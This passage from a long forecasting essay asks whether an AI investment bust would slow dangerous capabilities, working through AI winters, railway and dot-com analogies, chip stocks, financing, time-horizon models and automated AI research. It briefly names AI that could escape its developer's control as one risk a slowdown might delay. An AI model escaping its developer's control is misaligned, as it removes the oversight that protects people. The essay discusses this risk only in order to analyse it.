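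Two decisions in 1973 did reduce funding. In Britain, a report by the mathematician James Lighthill gave the government's research council grounds to withdraw money from the country's main AI laboratory, in Edinburgh. In the United States, the main backer of AI research at MIT and Stanford had been the military research agency ARPA (later DARPA), and Congress barred it from funding work without a direct military use. But the field as a whole kept growing. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computer scientists, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Haigh suggests that the cuts hit a few famous laboratories hardest, and that researchers from those laboratories later wrote the memoirs. Membership measures interest in the field, though, and interest can grow for years without the machines becoming much more capable.

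The second AI winter did happen. In the early 1980s companies and governments put large sums into expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of rules taken from human specialists. The best-known one configured orders for the computer maker DEC, which said that this system and a related one saved more than $40 million a year. Few other companies had such success, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also by Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, because someone had to keep the rules up to date. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to do it. Most customers couldn't afford that, and the market collapsed.

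Public funding fell as well. In 1983 DARPA had launched a large programme to build AI for the military, including a self-driving vehicle, but it dropped the vehicle at the end of 1987. Grants became harder to get, and Haigh found for a later column that combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. Senator argues in *Implications for AI Research* that if the present boom ends in a commercial bust, research funding will fall too.

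Some of the work survived. DARPA's speech recognition projects made good progress, and research it had funded at Carnegie Mellon University became a foundation for later self-driving vehicles. Programmers kept using rule-based methods in ordinary business software, under other names. In South Korea, AI funding and publications kept rising. Researchers also kept working on neural networks, the approach behind today's models, but they called it "machine learning" or "pattern recognition" because "AI" had come to mean something else.

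This case best supports the view that a bust would remove the danger. The technology that investors abandoned was too weak to do what its sellers had promised, and AI did not return to prominence until the 2010s. If a bust in 2027 had the same effect, new dangerous abilities might not appear until about 2050, much too late to coincide with the bust.

An investment bust today may not affect AI as earlier ones did. Haigh thinks early AI was so vulnerable because it relied on a handful of laboratories, expensive computers and a few government funders, and had almost nothing to sell. Frontier AI is also concentrated and expensive, but its developers have paying customers and, in some cases, rich parent companies. Expert systems failed before they became dangerous to anyone, whereas OpenAI has already built Astra.

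### Carlota Perez's theory of crashes and golden ages

The economist Carlota Perez thinks crashes like these are a normal stage in the spread of a major technology. Her 2002 book, *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, describes a series of revolutions since the first factories, including steam and railways, electricity and steel, cars and mass production, and information technology.

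According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), each technological revolution begins with an installation period of 20 to 30 years, when entrepreneurs try out new business models and speculators pour in money. This almost always leads to a bubble and a crash. Institutions then adapt to the technology, which spreads through the whole economy during a deployment period of another 20 to 30 years. Perez calls the good years after the crash a golden age.

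The theory broadly fits railways and the internet, which both spread widely after their crashes. If AI followed the same pattern, an investment bust would come before the years when AI is used most.

The main difficulty with Perez's theory is deciding when the crash has happened. As the technology newsletter Stratechery points out, her book presented the dot-com crash as the turning point for information technology. By 2019 she had changed her mind. She wrote that there had been two frenzies and still no golden age, and she now counts the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis as part of the same turning point. She may well be right about the history, but a theory whose turning points can last for decades is very hard to refute. It also gives investors and regulators little help in telling whether an AI crash would begin the deployment period or only end another frenzy. A similar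 problem arises with railways, because Britain had railway bubbles in the 1830s, 1840s and 1860s.

It also isn't clear where AI belongs in Perez's scheme. In 2019 she listed it among the technologies of the current revolution, which began with microprocessors in the 1970s. Someone who thinks AI starts a new revolution would get different dates.

### How AI differs from track and fibre

Odlyzko, an expert on the railway figures, told Harford that he wasn't impressed by comparisons between railways and AI. He said people in the 1840s understood how railways worked and what they were for better than people today understand generative AI.

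Another difference is that fibre lasts for decades, while an AI chip loses most of its economic value within a few years, as newer chips overtake it and heavy use wears it out. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University therefore doubts that a glut of three-year-old chips would help newcomers as cheap fibre did, because established companies could still afford the latest ones. Wu is more hopeful about what a bust would leave behind, but his examples are mainly data centres and improvements to the power grid. These last longer than chips, but a data centre without up-to-date chips isn't much use for training a frontier model.

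AI does have some durable assets. A trained model is a file, which doesn't wear out and can run on whatever chips are left. Algorithmic progress also lets the same chips do more, just as better equipment at each end let the same optical fibre carry 100 times as much data. But telecoms companies made that hundredfold gain during the boom, when there was plenty of money for new equipment.

A bigger difference is the cost of continuing. Odlyzko estimated in 2002 that carrying all the traffic on the main US links would cost about $2 billion a year at market prices. Traffic could double several times without anyone laying another long-distance cable. Goldman Sachs forecasts about $765 billion in AI-related capital spending in 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first leaves out local connections and the second covers much more than research. But developers have relied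 on ever more computing power to train better models, so a spending cut could slow frontier AI far more than past cuts slowed the internet.

As with half-built railways, some AI projects would continue after investors withdrew. A company that has paid for most of a training run or a data centre will usually finish it, even if it regrets starting. The projects most at risk are those not yet begun, such as a model that needs ten times as much compute as the last one. The first year or two after a fall in prices could therefore be misleading, because companies could still release impressive new models while quietly cancelling their successors.

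Finally, miles of track and terabytes of traffic measure how widely people used a technology, but they are weak evidence of whether it could do anything new. Trains reached many more towns in 1860 than in 1845, but the railway would be a good precedent for a jump in AI capability only if trains had become a different kind of machine after the crash.

Which of these cases is most relevant depends on the danger. AI is already capable of cyberattack, so even if a bust stalled development, the risk could still increase as use spread and more people got hold of capable models. The railway and internet cases are quite relevant to that danger. They are much less relevant to AI that could replace a weapons programme's leading scientists or escape its developer's control, because that may require systems that nobody has built yet. The late 1980s are a closer match for those dangers, and on that comparison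 a bust could reduce the risk.

Railways and the internet continued to develop after their investors lost money, so a technology need not stall when that happens. But these two cases don't show how likely AI is to do the same, because people remember them for having succeeded. They have mostly forgotten failures such as the rocket-powered locomotives that promoters advertised in the 1830s.

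## How soon would a fall in spending reduce the computing power available?

Computing power could keep growing for a while after investors turned against AI. The chips companies had already installed would keep running, and suppliers would still be delivering chips and finishing buildings ordered earlier. Similarly, in the 1840s, Britain's railway network grew fastest three years after railway shares peaked.

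Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thought past investment had already "baked in" much of the coming growth in compute. If companies cut spending now, he argued, the effects might not appear for a couple of years, and by then new advances might have attracted new money. He was replying to a reader of his newsletter who had argued that a bust would slow AI far more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet, because it would hold back growth in both compute and research staff. Todd agreed that a large, lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot, but his reply persuaded the reader that a downward spiral was less likely than they had thought.

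Todd also suggested that share prices could crash without investment falling much, because the hyperscalers' revenues don't swing much with the economy. He conceded that this had been more plausible when he first wrote, since companies now borrow for much more of their spending. Recent figures support his concession. In *AI data centers* (2026), the non-profit research institute Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Even if lenders refused them new money, these companies could still spend roughly what they earn. A financing freeze would stop their spending from growing, but wouldn't force them to halve it unless their other businesses suffered too.

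### The chips already installed

Each year's spending adds new chips, but developers train and run models on all the chips bought so far. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI estimate that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, 2026).

Suppose companies bought 100 units of computing power in the latest quarter. At that rate of growth, they bought about 79 units the quarter before, 63 the quarter before that, and so on. If nobody has retired any chips, the total stock is about 485 units, which is less than five quarters of purchases at the latest rate.

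If growth continues, companies will buy about 737 units over the next year, and the stock will reach 1,222 units, 2.5 times its present size. If quarterly sales stay at 100 units, companies will add 400 units, and the stock will reach 1.8 times its present size. If sales immediately halve to 50 units a quarter, it will reach 1.4 times its present size.

| Quarterly chip sales | Stock after one year | After two years | After three years | Time for the stock to double |
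|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep doubling every nine months | 2.5× | 6.3× | 16× | 9 months |
| Stay flat | 1.8× | 2.7× | 3.5× | 15 months |
| Halve at once | 1.4× | 1.8× | 2.2× | 29 months |
| Stop | 1× | 1× | 1× | Never |

The top row fits recent growth fairly well. Li estimated in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) that the installed stock grew 2.6-fold in a year.

In the two middle rows, the stock keeps growing, but more slowly from the start. After two years of flat sales, developers would have less than half the compute they would otherwise have had. So the installed stock prevents a loss of compute, but not slower growth. The slowdown could arrive two years late, as Todd suggested, only if earlier orders and half-finished buildings kept chip sales up in the meantime.

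The table counts computing power rather than money, so it leaves out gains in how much computing power a dollar buys. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that a dollar has historically bought about 30% more each year. If that continued, the stock would grow in the first year to about 2.0 times its starting size with flat spending, instead of 1.8, and to about 1.5 times with halved spending, instead of 1.4. Chipmakers might also cut prices if orders fell.

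Retiring old chips has little effect on the stock while sales are growing this fast, because chips more than four years old make up only about 2.5% of it. If sales stopped and owners scrapped every chip at the age of four, the stock would shrink by about 16% after two years and 40% after three. In practice, owners who couldn't get new chips would probably run the old ones for longer.

Some chips that companies have bought aren't running yet. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. If chips take three months to go into service, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running at that point. If they take six months, it was about 12 million. So even if sales had stopped then, the computing power in use would have grown by a quarter to two-thirds as companies installed the rest.

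Electricity supply also limits how quickly data centres can open. Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* reports that getting a grid connection took 12 to 18 months in 2022 and now takes four years or more. Sightline Climate, a research firm cited by Archdesk, tracked about 16 gigawatts (GW) of data centres due in 2026, of which only about 5 GW were under construction. A modest spending cut might therefore reduce computing power only slightly at first, because companies could start by dropping projects that were going to open late anyway.

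Chips can also sit idle for lack of customers, although there is little sign of that yet. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes demand as still exceeding supply.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Even if the world's total stopped growing, a frontier developer with enough cash could keep increasing its own compute for years by renting a larger share, but raising that cash would be harder in a bust.

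### From a loan to a released model

A developer that wants much more compute has to plan years ahead. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated how long each step takes and the level of compute investment at which it becomes the main obstacle.

| Main obstacle | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
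| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. Because investors then wait longer to see whether the last round of spending has paid off, it expected growth in compute to slow, with the first trillion-dollar cluster of chips arriving around 2035 instead of 2030. It also noted that lead times can shrink. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

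Epoch AI doesn't appear to have revised these lead times, and its later data on construction roughly agree with them. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the large sites Epoch AI tracks take from just over one year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. But the predicted slowdown in spending hasn't appeared. The 2025 analysis assumed that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year in dollar terms, but in November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic.

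Long lead times would delay both the damage from a bust and the recovery. If companies start no large sites in 2027, few will open in 2029, even if investors become enthusiastic again in 2028.

If lenders refused all new AI loans from the start of 2027, a very large data centre that got its construction loan just before then would open between the end of 2028 and the end of 2029. If a developer took, for illustration, six months to train a model there and three months to test it, the model would come out between autumn 2029 and autumn 2030.

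However, a data centre can't provide computing power without chips, which cost more than the building. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces almost $50 billion of debt behind one set of projects for Anthropic. The owners of five data centres raised about $15.2 billion of this to build them, before construction began. The other $34.5 billion funds a company set up to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Lenders release this money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives.

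Construction money is usually in place early, while much of the money for chips comes later. In a financing freeze, projects with both kinds of loan could continue if lenders kept their promises, but projects with only a construction loan could end up as empty buildings. Slow equipment deliveries can also leave buildings empty, even when financing is available. *Where are all the data centers*, an article in Where's Your Ed At by a persistent critic of the industry, describes a finished building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with barely any equipment inside.

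Epoch AI concludes from the Anthropic projects that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in compute. That is a fair reading of the market in early 2026, when lenders were willing to back a company with about $9 billion in annual revenue, but it doesn't show what they would do in a bust. Even then, they charged 8.5% interest on the riskiest part of the chip loan, compared with 5.75% on most of the part that the chip supplier Broadcom had promised to support.

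### How firm are the contracts?

Growth in computing power is assured only if companies complete the purchases they have agreed to make. Anthropic has disclosed its agreements in unusual detail. In a filing of 2 November 2026, it reported $895.4 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing power, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Eight days later, it raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

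Most of this money isn't due soon. In the first of these filings, Anthropic put the payments due within 12 months of the end of September 2026 at $69.8 billion, and those due by the end of 2030 at $447.5 billion. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. But even the first year's payments are slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter 2026 rate, when revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. Anthropic can cover them if revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep supplying money, but a bust could stop both.

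Anthropic could legally get out of some of the commitments. About $213.8 billion, or nearly a quarter, depends on conditions that haven't been met or comes with a right to terminate. Only $4.3 billion of this is due in the first 12 months, so near-term commitments are much firmer than later ones. Other contracts are easy to leave. Verdict's *Anthropic secures SpaceX deal* reports that either side can end Anthropic's agreement to rent computing power from SpaceX, which now owns xAI, with 90 days' notice. Epoch AI values the deal at up to $15 billion a year.

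The contracts with the big cloud companies are stricter. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) explains that Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. However, it pays only as they deliver the capacity. Anthropic has also warned investors that some of its suppliers need outside financing to buy chips and build sites. Without it, they may deliver late, deliver less or deliver nothing. Even a contract that Anthropic can't cancel therefore doesn't guarantee that the computing power will be built.

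It also doesn't guarantee that Anthropic will be able to pay. If a customer owes $10 billion and can pay only $6 billion, the supplier may accept smaller or later payments, because forcing the customer into bankruptcy could bring in even less. The supplier will be less willing to do this if other customers are waiting for the chips.

If Anthropic defaulted on the $34.5 billion chip lease, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment, and would cover up to $29 billion of the lenders' remaining losses. Someone would probably keep using the chips already installed. But Broadcom did not promise to finish Anthropic's expansion, so chips not yet delivered might never arrive.

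Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its purchases around a pessimistic growth forecast, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand is weaker than expected. This should protect the company against an ordinary slowdown, but less so against a bust in which customers and investors pull back at the same time. Anthropic has also signed several very large contracts since he spoke.

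OpenAI has also changed its building plans even without a bust. It expected its data-centre capacity to grow from 1.9 GW in 2025 to more than 10 GW in 2027, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, a survey of the company's American sites, notes that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene after construction had begun.

### How long could capabilities keep rising?

In the harshest case, companies stop buying chips immediately and cancel everything they can. Their working compute would still grow for three to six months as they installed the chips they already had. If training and testing take nine more months, as assumed earlier, the last models to benefit from that growth would appear 12 to 15 months after the buying stopped.

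If lenders refused new deals but honoured old ones, and developers kept paying their bills, chips bought with staged loans would keep arriving for about a year, which would allow larger models for roughly two years in all. The last data centres funded before the freeze could extend that to nearly four years if a company with profits from other businesses paid for the chips to fill them. Todd's "couple of years" is therefore reasonable for a financing freeze, but too long for a sudden halt in chip purchases.

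Progress would probably slow well before the end of either window, since *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) links growth in time horizons to growth in compute. Developers could lessen the slowdown by moving chips from serving customers to training. In 2025, Epoch AI thought such a shift could sustain fivefold yearly growth in training compute for another year or two, even if growth in total compute slowed. Developers may have already made part of this shift, and a company short of money would be reluctant to take chips from paying customers.

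Algorithmic progress could continue after the last new chips arrived, so these windows apply only to the gains that come from extra compute.

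## How much would slower growth in computing power delay dangerous capabilities?

Algorithmic progress also needs chips, because researchers test new methods by running experiments. If finding better methods takes more and more experiments, a spending cut would eventually slow algorithmic progress as well as growth in computing power. But a bust might delay dangerous AI by much less if AI systems can find better methods using the chips already installed.

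### A model of the delay

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker take the first view. They start from two trends. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of leading models on software tasks doubled about every seven months, according to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Over the same period, the compute that developers used for research also grew at a steady percentage rate. Two equations connect these trends. The first is:

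Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon at a 50% success rate, C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the methods, and F is whatever function turns their product into a time horizon. The second equation comes from economists' models of innovation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. The equation gives the speed at which methods improve, and dividing both sides by A gives the percentage rate, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate rises with experimental compute but falls as methods improve, because researchers have already found the easier ideas. It can hold steady only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β, so in the long run methods improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.

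If training and experiments keep the same shares of research compute, A and C both grow in step with it, and the result is:

growth in Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth in research compute

Here s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when A × C rises by 1%. Since time horizons and research compute both grew at steady rates, s must have been roughly constant. If s stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

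Growth here means compound growth. If a developer's compute has been growing fourfold a year, halving that growth means compute doubles each year, so the next fourfold increase takes two years instead of one. If compute stopped growing, methods would still improve, but more slowly each year.

The authors tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes, trained with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. If the theory is right, plotting the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of compute should give straight lines with the same slope. After allowing each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). Adjusting for the small and large Llama models having had the same training data raised this to 95% (0.949).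 The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute nearly triples the time horizon.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker call this broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive. They had only two model families, they inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and the gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models. A more important limitation in a bust is that the test compares models built with the same methods, so it checks only the first equation and can't show whether finding better methods takes more compute. Historical trends don't settle that either, because developers were also hiring more researchers and collecting more data over the same years.

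### The delay in months

A working day is about 8 hours and a working month about 167, so going from one-day tasks to one-month tasks takes a 21-fold increase in time horizon, or about 4.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that takes 31 months. If compute growth halves, each doubling takes 14 months and the total rises to 61 months, a delay of two and a half years.

A bust could cut the growth rate of computing power by more than half. If companies halved their chip purchases at once, the world's stock of chips would grow about 1.4-fold in the following year instead of 2.5-fold, which would reduce its continuously compounded growth rate by nearly two-thirds. If a developer's research compute grew at the same rate as the stock, it would double about every 19 months instead of every seven.

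The paper forecasts the effect of a mild slowdown, not a bust. It uses OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under those projections, compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and then more slowly. Even this would delay AI that can complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, and would delay 80% reliability on those tasks by seven years.

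The delay is longer at 80% because models reach that standard later, so more of the progress towards it happens in the years of slower computing growth. The delays also grow if extra compute brings smaller and smaller gains, as the levelling-off in the test might suggest. Allowing for that raised the delay to one-week tasks from two years to seven.

These dates are now outdated. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. After METR revised its tests and measured newer models, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

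One of those newer models was Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Reaching a one-month horizon would take another 3.8 doublings. Models would get there in spring 2028 at the old pace, or in spring 2027 at one doubling every four months. Both dates fall around or before the start of the slowdown that was expected to delay this milestone until 2033.

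| Growth in research compute | From one-day to one-month tasks, if the normal doubling time is 7 months | The same, if it is 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | 31 months | 18 months |
| Halves | 61 months | 35 months |
| Falls to a quarter | 123 months | 70 months |

The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tests contain few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By November 2026, the abilities most useful for AI research had become harder to measure, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

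The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A modest improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one. Leading models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so some of the apparent speed-up in those years may come from the scale. The worked example starts at eight hours, well above that range.

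### Progress that outran compute

Research compute didn't start growing faster in 2024 and 2025, but time horizons did. If the two were strictly proportional, that couldn't have happened.

The most likely cause of the speed-up in capabilities is a change in training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. From late 2024 they used far more reinforcement learning to produce "reasoning" models. Epoch AI found that capabilities sped up at about that time on three of the four measures it examined. The exception was a coding test that differs from the problems recent training has focused on, because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

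*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. They were about equally good at predicting text, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

A jump like this may be hard to repeat. Suppose a developer uses 99 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning. Multiplying the reinforcement learning by ten raises the total only from 100 units to 109. A second tenfold increase raises it to 199, and a third to 1,099. Reinforcement learning can grow much faster than total compute while it is small, but once it makes up half the total, it can grow only about as fast as the total does. On this account, the paper's rule would hold over a decade but fail over two or three years whenever researchers find a new use for their existing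 compute that needs only a small share of it.

Something similar may have happened to pretraining in 2026. A model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In November, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Normally each further drop of the same size takes a larger multiple of compute than the last, so if compute grows steadily, the loss should fall more and more slowly.

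One explanation is mostly consistent with the proportional model. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and could apply two years of research at once, with plenty of compute. The earlier figures fit this explanation. As Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Mowshowitz also reports the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape could result from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of code was small.

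If gw is right, the seven-fold acceleration was mostly developers catching up on a backlog of unused ideas and compute, and it won't last. That is only partly reassuring, because developers could enter a bust with a similar backlog and draw on it for a year or two after their compute stopped growing.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, shows Anthropic's falling loss curve but stresses that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. If a bust stopped larger pretraining runs, the effect would appear in the loss figures immediately, but models might keep improving through later training.

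### Could AI do the research without more chips?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker left researchers out of the second equation because they assumed that experiments, rather than people, limit progress. They acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips.

Automated AI research could make that assumption wrong. A researcher thinks of a change to a model, writes the code, runs it on chips and interprets the results. AI systems can now do much of this work, and a developer can run thousands of copies of them. But each experiment still takes chips and time. The dispute is over how much additional thinking and coding can make up for fewer experiments.

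Two simple formulas show how the effect of scarce compute depends on whether labour can replace it. Let L be research labour and E experimental compute, both starting at 1. In one formula, methods improve at a rate of √(L × E), so plenty of labour can make up for a shortage of compute. In the other, the rate is 2 / (1/L + 1/E), so the scarcer input limits progress.

| | Labour can replace experiments | Experiments set a limit |
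|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| Ten times the labour | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Ten times the labour, half the experiments | 2.2 | 0.95 |
| Unlimited labour, same experiments | No limit | 2 |

If a company loses half its experimental compute but gains ten times the labour, it improves its methods more than twice as fast as before in the left-hand column, and slightly slower than before in the right-hand column.

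The best evidence so far on which column is closer to the truth comes from inside Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it.

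Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labour must have risen if better methods alone doubled the overall pace of progress. Capability depends on both methods and training compute, so methods must be improving two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter about equally, as in the left-hand column, labour must have risen by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use them up, so Cotra guesses that the present figure is about ten times. Anthropic's staff put it at about twelve.

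In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that a doubling rules out the strongest bottleneck views, because extra labour would have made little difference if experiments had been a tight limit. Davidson still thinks compute could become the limit later, and considers this to have always been the most plausible bottleneck view.

There are reasons to be less sure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Anthropic may have good commercial reasons for the redactions,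 but outsiders can't check the analysis that matters most here.

The doubling could also have another cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If reasoning caused OpenAI's speedup and AI assistance caused Anthropic's, it is odd that Anthropic had only one speedup, with no separate one from reasoning. Anthropic may instead have benefited from reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did. The public figures don't show which explanation is right, though METR's unpublished evidence might.

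The most important objection for predicting the effects of a bust concerns compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when researchers become more productive, their company has good reason to give them more compute to test their ideas. Allowing for this extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. The argument rests on a model in which progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, halving experimental compute slows progress by 27%, which a company can make up with 76% more labour. So even in Tadepalli's model, developers could make up for lost compute in a bust, as long as AI keeps making researchers more productive.

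Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year when METR made its assessment. A bottleneck could easily go unnoticed while compute is growing that fast, so the absence of one in 2026 is weak evidence that a company whose compute has stopped growing would not hit one.

The paper's appendix gives a rough idea of how much difference AI labour could make. It adds researchers to the second equation and, using estimates for OpenAI, gives labour two-thirds of the weight and experiments one-third. If the number of staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts growth in time horizons by about 45%, instead of 50%.

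The same formula gives a much shorter delay if AI multiplies research labour. Suppose a developer's time horizon doubles every seven months while its compute grows fourfold a year and its research staff grows 1.6-fold. If compute stops growing, the doubling time rises to about 50 months. If compute stops growing but AI makes research labour grow tenfold a year, the doubling time rises only to about 10 months. This calculation isn't in the original paper, and it assumes that labour can keep replacing experiments indefinitely. Labour would also have to keep growing tenfold every year, and the AIs doing the research would need chips that a company short of money would also need for its customers.

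Some of that labour can substitute for extra compute. A training script that runs in half the time lets a developer do twice as many experiments on the same chips. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours of active work, a 1.8-fold speed-up over an AI only months older. But this was a small pilot with one task, and any script can be sped up only so far.

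Other improvements may be out of reach without larger training runs, because some methods help little in small models and a lot in big ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. If training runs stop growing, researchers miss the gains that would have appeared in larger runs. Davidson expects this to slow progress only slightly, based on a guess about how companies measure their progress.

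Better data is another source of efficiency. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. A developer would keep its data in a bust, and AI systems could help to filter and improve it. But these training runs used 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of California's threshold for a frontier model, so the split between data and model design may differ at the frontier.

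On balance, the 2026 evidence counts against the paper's assumption that only experimental compute matters, but it doesn't show that a developer could go years without growth in compute. Davidson estimates that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even without a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research further. If a bust halved the pace of progress, the low end of that estimate would bring it back to about today's pace.

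The date of full automation therefore matters a lot. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect it to become possible in 2027 for a company to prefer an all-AI research team to the best human researchers working without AI. Their forecast assumes nobody deliberately slows down, and it relies heavily on METR's assessment. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them gave this only a 50% chance before 2029, so the forecast could easily change again. If they are right, a bust in 2027 could come too late to prevent automation, because chips funded before the bust would still be arriving.

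### Which dangers would a slowdown delay?

Slower growth in compute delays only the abilities that models don't have yet. A bust in 2027 would not delay the ability to carry out the kind of cyberattack that OpenAI's Astra can already perform.

For other abilities, the delay depends on how far away they are. If growth halves, each ability takes twice as long to arrive, so the delay equals the time it would otherwise have taken. Suppose models start 2027 with a time horizon of 80 hours (two working weeks), roughly what they would have if horizons had doubled every four months since Opus 4.6. Suppose also that compute growth halves immediately and that the proportional model is right.

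| Time horizon | Arrives without a slowdown | Arrives if growth halves | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | After 4 months | After 8 months | 4 months |
| Six working months | After 15 months | After 29 months | 15 months |
| Three working years | After 25 months | After 50 months | 25 months |

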